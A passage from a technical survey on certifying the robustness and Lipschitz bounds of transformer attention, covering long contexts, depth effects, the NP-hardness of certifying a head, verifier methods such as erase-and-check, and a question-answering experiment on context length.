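For twelve layers the formula gives a limit of 78, while multiplying the separate limits of $\sqrt{512}$ gives $1.8\times10^{16}$. The formula also shows that once the network is deep enough for one token to reach all $n$ outputs, the limit is $\sqrt n$ again and grows with context length.

Windowed attention can be accurate on images. *LipsFormer* (2023) modifies Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of an image. It uses scaled cosine similarity attention, whose proved bound grows like $n^2$, but $n$ is fixed within each window. The smallest Swin-based LipsFormer classified 82.7% of ImageNet images correctly after 300 rounds of training.

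However, this accuracy does not come with a useful certificate. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training. The rescaling of queries and keys also needs a small constant to stay smooth, and LipsFormer's official code sets that constant to zero, which may leave the layer without any finite bound.

### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, control the effect of the query in a different way. Their layer separates the query $x$ from the context tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and computes

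$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\eta\sum_ja_j\,Gy_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{x\cdot Gy_j}}{\sum_le^{x\cdot Gy_l}} .$$

The same matrix $G$ produces both the scores and the values, so the sum is the gradient of $\log\sum_je^{x\cdot Gy_j}$, a convex function of $x$. The layer takes one step of gradient descent on this function.

The derivative of the sum with respect to $x$ is the attention-weighted covariance matrix of the vectors $Gy_j$. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\max_j\|Gy_j\|^2$. If $\eta \le 2/\max_j\|Gy_j\|^2$ for all allowed tokens, the derivative of the whole layer has eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query for any number of context tokens.

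In the earlier example with tokens at $-10$, 0 and 10, the variance of 66.7 made standard attention very sensitive to the token at zero. With $G=1$ and $\eta=2/100$, the gradient layer multiplies a small change in the query by $1-0.02\cdot66.7=-0.33$, which shrinks it.

The guarantee for the context is weaker. Furuya and colleagues prove only that the output is $C$-Lipschitz in the 1-Wasserstein distance between contexts, with a constant $C$ that depends on the domain. In self-attention every token is both query and context, and one token can still influence all outputs. If all tokens lie in a ball of radius $R$ and $\eta$ takes its largest permitted value, the proof of inequality (1) gives

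$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;1+2\Big(1+\frac1\kappa\Big)\sqrt n ,$$

where $\kappa=\|G\|R^2$. At $\kappa=100$ and a million tokens this is 2,021, about 50 times less than for standard attention, but it still grows like $\sqrt n$. The improvement comes from small steps. The layer can move a token by at most $2R/\kappa$, which is 2% of the radius at $\kappa=100$.

#### What the layer can approximate

Furuya and colleagues alternate these layers with perceptron layers that are also gradient steps. They prove that such networks can approximate any scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, provided the tokens come from a closed, bounded set. For every error $\varepsilon>0$, some network with the same two Lipschitz bounds stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function for all queries and contexts of any length.

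The proof relies on two properties of the networks. They can represent the maximum and the minimum of any two of their functions, and at any two inputs, they can match any two output values that differ by strictly less than the Lipschitz limit allows. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then extends the approximation from pairs of inputs to the whole set.

The theorem guarantees only that some network satisfies the limits and does not give a method for training one. The architecture alone does not enforce the limits, because the matrices at the start and end of the network may have any norm. The permitted step size also depends on the set of vectors that can reach each layer, which Furuya and colleagues describe as hard to estimate.

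The limit on the context also rules out some useful functions, such as copying one number from a single token among $n$. Changing that number by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta$ but changes the context by only $\delta/n$ in the 1-Wasserstein distance. $C$ must therefore be at least $n$, so no fixed $C$ allows this kind of retrieval at every length.

### Training with limited weight norms

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout the training of language models. They used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. After each step they kept the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit, either by rescaling the whole matrix or by lowering only its largest singular values. They also removed the normalization layers.

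The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of validation tokens that a model predicted correctly. The norm limit applies to the weight matrices, with a rescaling for their shape.

| Model | Norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
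| Rescaled matrices | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Lowered singular values | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Rescaled matrices | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The figure for LipsFormer is probably too low. Its formula uses the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues substituted the dimension of an attention head, 128.

#### Why the bound reaches $10^{264}$

The other bounds use the max-over-tokens norm and do not depend on context length, so $10^{264}$, which comes from depth, would be the same for ten tokens as for a million.

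The network combines each block's input and output in a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\,\mathrm{block}(x)$. If the block has Lipschitz constant $L$, this step multiplies the bound by at most $1-\alpha+\alpha L$. With a norm limit of 1, every block has $L\le1$, so adding more blocks does not increase the bound. The final layer multiplies its outputs by 8, and the bound for the whole network stays below 10.

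With a limit of 16, each block can amplify changes and the token vectors can also become larger from layer to layer, and these two effects compound. The attention bound grows with the square of the vectors' size because it contains the product of a value's size and a query's or key's size.

In a rough calculation with 12 layers (the depth of GPT-2 small), $\alpha=1/24$ and every matrix at norm 16, the limit on the size of the token vectors grows by a factor of about 47 per layer. The final Lipschitz bound is about $10^{274}$, close to the reported value. The growth of the limit on vector size alone contributes a factor of about $10^{221}$.

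Real activations were far below these limits. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The certificate is therefore probably very loose, although small activations do not prove a small Lipschitz constant.

#### Limiting the growth with depth

A normalization layer that never amplifies changes would stop the vectors from growing. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* uses

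$$x\;\mapsto\;\frac{\tau x}{\sqrt{\tau^2+r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square size of $x$. The result always has a size below $\tau$, and the map has Lipschitz constant 1. It is RMSNorm with a much larger stabilizing constant than usual, so it shortens long vectors but leaves short ones almost unchanged.

With this normalization before every attention layer, each layer's bound no longer depends on how many layers came before it. If each attention layer has $L=201$, as in inequality (5), and $\alpha=1/24$, twelve of them multiply the bound by about $4\times10^{11}$. This factor is still far too large for most purposes, but its exponent now grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number.

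Shallow models do much better. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on Shakespeare's works with a bound below 2. It reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a six-layer baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

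## Why do long-context models look especially hard to certify?

Long-context models are hard to certify mainly because they are deep, have large attention scores and multiply queries by keys. These properties make certification difficult even for short texts, and certifying a single head is NP-hard with only two tokens. Length makes certification harder still because it adds computation, gives an attacker more tokens to change and requires larger gaps between scores.

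The table compares the lengths at which researchers have tested different methods with the context windows of two models.

| Method | Model | What may change | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment program (Ataei) | single heads of GPT-2 small | every token in view, within a ball | 13 |
| Exact solver (Ataei) | single heads of GPT-2 small | every token except the query, within a ball | 22 |
| Exact softmax bound in CROWN (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi) | small attention models for images of digits | every pixel | 49 |
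| Bound propagation with tuned planes (Liu and colleagues) | text encoders with up to six layers | the vector of one word | single sentences or reviews |
| Local Jacobian bound (Yudin and colleagues) | vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B | very small changes only | 1,500 |
| *Context window* | GPT-2 small | | 1,024 |
| *Context window* | Kimi K3 | | 1,000,000 |

Kimi K3's context window holds about 77,000 times as many tokens as the largest moment program covered. Ataei's faster methods have handled between 10,000 and a million keys, but only on artificial tokens or when the score intervals were already known.

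The choice of test data explains part of the difference. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) mentions only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification (judging whether a text is positive or negative). *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) also used short inputs, either images of handwritten digits or sentences from film reviews.

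Researchers had trouble certifying other parts of the transformer before they tried long texts. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on models with at most three layers. They left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly, and they removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization to get tighter bounds.

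### Does depth multiply the effect of length?

A transformer adds the output of each attention layer to the layer's input. If attention alone can magnify a change by $\sqrt n$, the two together can magnify it by up to $1+\sqrt n$. Over twelve layers, these factors multiply to

$$\big(1+\sqrt{1024}\big)^{12}\approx1.7\times10^{18}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(1+\sqrt{10^6}\big)^{12}\approx10^{36}.$$

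The product is a large overestimate because it would be accurate only if every layer received the change that it magnifies most. Growth by $\sqrt n$ occurs when the change to one token spreads to all $n$ outputs. Once every token has moved by the same $\delta$, the next layer's averages of those tokens also move by $\delta$. Adding the layer's input gives a change of $2\delta$, not $(1+\sqrt n)\,\delta$.

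For fixed attention weights, a short calculation gives a much better bound. Let $P_1,\dots,P_{12}$ be the weight matrices of the layers, and let all value matrices equal the identity. The twelve layers then multiply a change by

$$(I+P_{12})\cdots(I+P_2)(I+P_1).$$

All entries are nonnegative and every row of each factor sums to 2, so every row of the product sums to $2^{12}=4{,}096$. The norm of the product is therefore at most $4{,}096\sqrt n$, where the factor $\sqrt n$ appears only once regardless of the number of layers. This bound is 131,072 at 1,024 tokens and about 4.1 million at a million tokens.

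The attention weights also change when tokens move. A proof can account for this in the max-over-tokens norm and convert to the Frobenius norm once at the end, so $\sqrt n$ again appears only once. With $\|V\|=1$, $\kappa=100$ and a million tokens, the bound for twelve attention layers with residual connections is about $5\times10^{30}$. Length contributes 3 of these roughly 31 orders of magnitude, and depth and large scores contribute the rest. Including the perceptron and normalization layers would add further factors that do not depend on $n$. The bound of $10^{264}$ for a trained language model, discussed earlier, also came from depth.

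Depth also makes proofs looser when the texts stay short. Liu and colleagues compared their tuned planes for products with the fixed plane of Shi and colleagues on models of different depths, using the same collections of sentences and reviews. With one layer, both certified similar radii. With six layers, the tuned planes certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, so the fixed plane's error mattered much more. The fixed-plane method's average time on film reviews rose from 0.06 seconds with one layer to 11.4 seconds with six.

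### More tokens to change

A longer text gives an attacker more places to make a change, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. If each of 1,000 tokens has ten possible replacements, there are $10^{1000}$ texts. But a single head can be certified without checking each one. Ataei's exact method for listed substitutions computes a score for each pair of a query candidate and a key candidate, then solves a separate equation for each query candidate. This takes about 100,000 scores for 1,000 tokens and 100 million for a million tokens.

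With several layers, verifiers have to approximate. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) introduces DeepT, a verifier that can certify a text when an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long on the sequences DeepT certified. *GaLileo* (2024), by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, reports that most earlier work on changes within a ball around each word's vector allowed only one or two words to change. Its verifier allows three or more.

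The number of changeable tokens also affects computing time. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* compares two ways to propagate linear bounds. For an input of $n$ tokens, the first works only backwards from the output and needs a number of coefficient matrices that grows like $n^2$, because every output position may depend on every input position. The second, used by Shi and colleagues, works forwards through the attention layers and expresses each bound in terms of the changeable tokens alone. The number of matrices then grows like $n$, but their size grows with the number of changeable tokens, so the total size again grows like $n^2$ if all $n$ tokens may change.

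If an attacker inserts a word near the beginning of a text, almost every other word shifts position, and with absolute position encodings this changes all their vectors. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for decoders that handles such edits by tracking the position encodings. Earlier transformer verifiers covered only changes that preserve text length, such as word substitutions.

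#### Counting the checks in erase-and-check

Some text-level guarantees do not analyse attention. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2024) proposes erase-and-check, a method for filters that detect harmful prompts. It deletes tokens from a prompt in many ways, runs the filter on each shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the method rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

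The number of checks comes from counting the possible deletions, and it includes one check of the whole prompt. In the table, $n$ is the length of the prompt the method receives, including the attacker's tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Number of checks | $d=3$, 1,000 tokens | $d=3$, a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the end | $d+1$ | 4 | 4 |
| in one block anywhere | $1+dn-\tfrac12d(d-1)$ | 2,998 | 2,999,998 |
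| scattered | $\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom nk$ | $1.7\times10^8$ | $1.7\times10^{17}$ |

The number of checks does not depend on the prompt length $n$ if the added tokens must come at the end. It grows in proportion to $n$ if they can form a block anywhere in the prompt, and roughly as $n^d$ if $d$ tokens can be scattered throughout. Each check also takes longer on a longer prompt.

More checks also create more chances to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter had a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each shortened version, independently of the others, it would reject about 26% of harmless prompts over 2,998 checks. Errors on nearly identical prompts are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

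### A larger lead for one key

An attention head is easy to certify if one key's score stays far enough above all the others, but the required lead grows with the number of keys.

Ataei gives a rule for when the greedy certificate is accurate enough. The guaranteed lead is the lowest score that the leading key can have, minus the highest score that any other key can have, over all allowed inputs. The gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if

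$$\text{lead}\;\ge\;\log\frac{4(n-1)\,r_v}{\varepsilon},$$

where $r_v$ is half the range of the values along the chosen output direction.

Each competing key has at most $e^{-\text{lead}}$ times the leading key's weight, so all $n-1$ together receive at most $(n-1)e^{-\text{lead}}$ of the attention. The weights assumed in the certificate can therefore differ from the true weights by at most $4(n-1)e^{-\text{lead}}$ in total. Multiplying this bound by $r_v$ gives the formula's limit on the output error.

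| Allowed gap $\varepsilon$ | Lead with 13 keys | Lead with 1,000 keys | Lead with a million keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $r_v$ | 6.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| 1% of $r_v$ | 8.5 | 12.9 | 19.8 |

A thousandfold increase in context length raises the required lead by only 6.9. Trained models can produce much larger score differences, since their weights and token lengths allow scores of 100 or more. The difficulty is guaranteeing the lead for every allowed input. As reported earlier, hardly any GPT-2 head had a guaranteed lead of any size, even with at most 13 tokens in view.

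The rule also assumes the worst case, in which every competitor is equally close to the leading key. Suppose that among a million keys, ten competitors are 10 points behind and all others are 25 points behind. With a lead of 10, the rule gives no useful guarantee. But the competitors' combined weight is at most

$$10\,e^{-10}+999{,}989\,e^{-25}\approx0.00047$$

times the leading key's weight, and the same argument limits the gap to about 0.19% of $r_v$. The ten close competitors account for 97% of this total. A long context therefore need not be difficult if most of its tokens are clearly irrelevant to the query.

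### Hard with two tokens

Ataei's hardness proof shows most clearly that the difficulty does not depend on length, because it turns the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, into an attention head with two tokens. The problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Give each point $j$ a number $u'_j$, which is 1 in one group and $-1$ in the other. For an edge between points $j$ and $k$, the difference $u'_j-u'_k$ is 2 or $-2$ if the cut separates them, and 0 if it doesn't. A construction by Alon and Naor represents each edge by two matrix rows, one that computes this difference and one that computes its negative. Let $Q$ be the whole matrix, and let $u$ contain one sign for each row. With the best choice of signs, each cut edge contributes 4, so

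$$\max_{u,\,u'}\;u^\top Q\,u'=4\times(\text{number of edges in the maximum cut}).$$

Ataei stores $u'$ in the coordinates of one token and $u$ in the coordinates of the other, which supplies the query. The weight matrices are set so that the query gives the first token the score

$$s=\frac{u^\top Qu'}{T},$$

where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $Q$. The query token gives itself a score of zero. The first token has the value 1 and the query token has the value 0. The output is therefore $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which rises with $s$, and its maximum reveals the size of the maximum cut. In the certification problem, each coordinate of $u$ and $u'$ may lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1. This makes no difference, because the score is linear in each coordinate separately and so has a maximum where every coordinate is 1 or $-1$.

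For example, any division of a triangle's three points cuts at most two of its three edges, so the largest score is $8/12$ and the largest output is 0.661. If a division could cut all three, the largest output would be 0.731. A method that always computed the exact maximum could therefore solve the maximum cut problem for any graph. Larger graphs need longer token vectors but no additional tokens. For 1,000 points and 5,000 edges, each of the two vectors has 11,002 coordinates.

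#### Approximate answers are hard too

A similar argument applies to inexact certificates and proves the limit mentioned earlier, that no efficient method can guarantee a gap below 1/200 of the output's range. Ataei replaces $T$ with an estimate of the largest value of $u^\top Qu'$, so that the score can move by between 1.12 and 2. A method with such a small gap would then let us compute the size of the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038. Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 17/16, or 1.0625, unless P = NP.

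Ataei also cites a stronger limit for the scores alone. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the largest score of two tokens, each varying within a box, to within a factor smaller than Grothendieck's constant, which lies between 1.676 and 1.783. A semidefinite program already achieves this factor.

#### Where length could still matter

These problems are hard because the query and key are multiplied together. If the query is fixed, Ataei's exact solver takes time roughly linear in the number of keys. A head with a million tokens can therefore be easy to certify when its query is fixed, even though a head with two tokens can be hard when its query varies.

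The hardness proofs need boxes, whose corners represent the possible cuts. If two tokens vary in balls centred at zero and their values are fixed, the largest score is a matrix norm times the two radii, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or when the values vary, so more tokens might still make it harder in theory for those inputs.

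### A loose certificate does not mean a fragile model

Different methods can give very different certificates for the same model. Ataei also tested interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the computation. On GPT-2 heads with a fixed query and token changes of 2%, its median gap was 16.8 times the output's range of motion, compared with 4.8% of that range for the moment program. The heads, allowed inputs and true worst cases were identical, so the difference came entirely from the proof methods.

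*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks that are known in advance to be robust, so a failure to certify one is due to the verifier rather than the network. In one construction with softmax attention, each query keeps the same highest-scoring key under every allowed change to the input. A bound on the change in the attention output then proves that the classification stays the same, provided its original margin is large enough.

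#### Accuracy as the context grows

Models also answer some questions less accurately when the context contains more irrelevant text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, on 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a single passage, and 200 from HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several documents.

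Each question came with a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer. Unrelated passages from the same data set, none containing the correct answer, came before it. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | Questions | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
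| gpt-4.1-mini | HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

On HotpotQA, both models lost about half their accuracy, mostly before the context reached 1,024 tokens. On SQuAD, they lost 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. With 200 questions, the smaller drop could be due to chance.

Dhara and Sheth suggest that irrelevant text dilutes attention. In their simplest model, the relevant passage receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, so its attention falls to an eighth of its original level when the context grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens. If the chance of success on each fact is proportional to this attention, accuracy should fall to an eighth when the model needs one fact and to 1/64 when it needs two. The actual drops were much smaller, so the models must have favoured relevant text.

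The HotpotQA result may also reflect missing evidence. A 256-token passage around the answer can leave out other facts the question requires. A model might still guess correctly from that passage alone, but guess wrongly when unrelated passages add more possible answers. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of length from that of missing evidence.

A certificate for small changes at a fixed length would not cover this experiment, which adds as many as 1,792 tokens to the text. It would also not guarantee correct answers, because it only limits how far an output can move from the original output, which may itself be wrong. A model could have a tight certificate at 2,048 tokens and still get most HotpotQA questions wrong.
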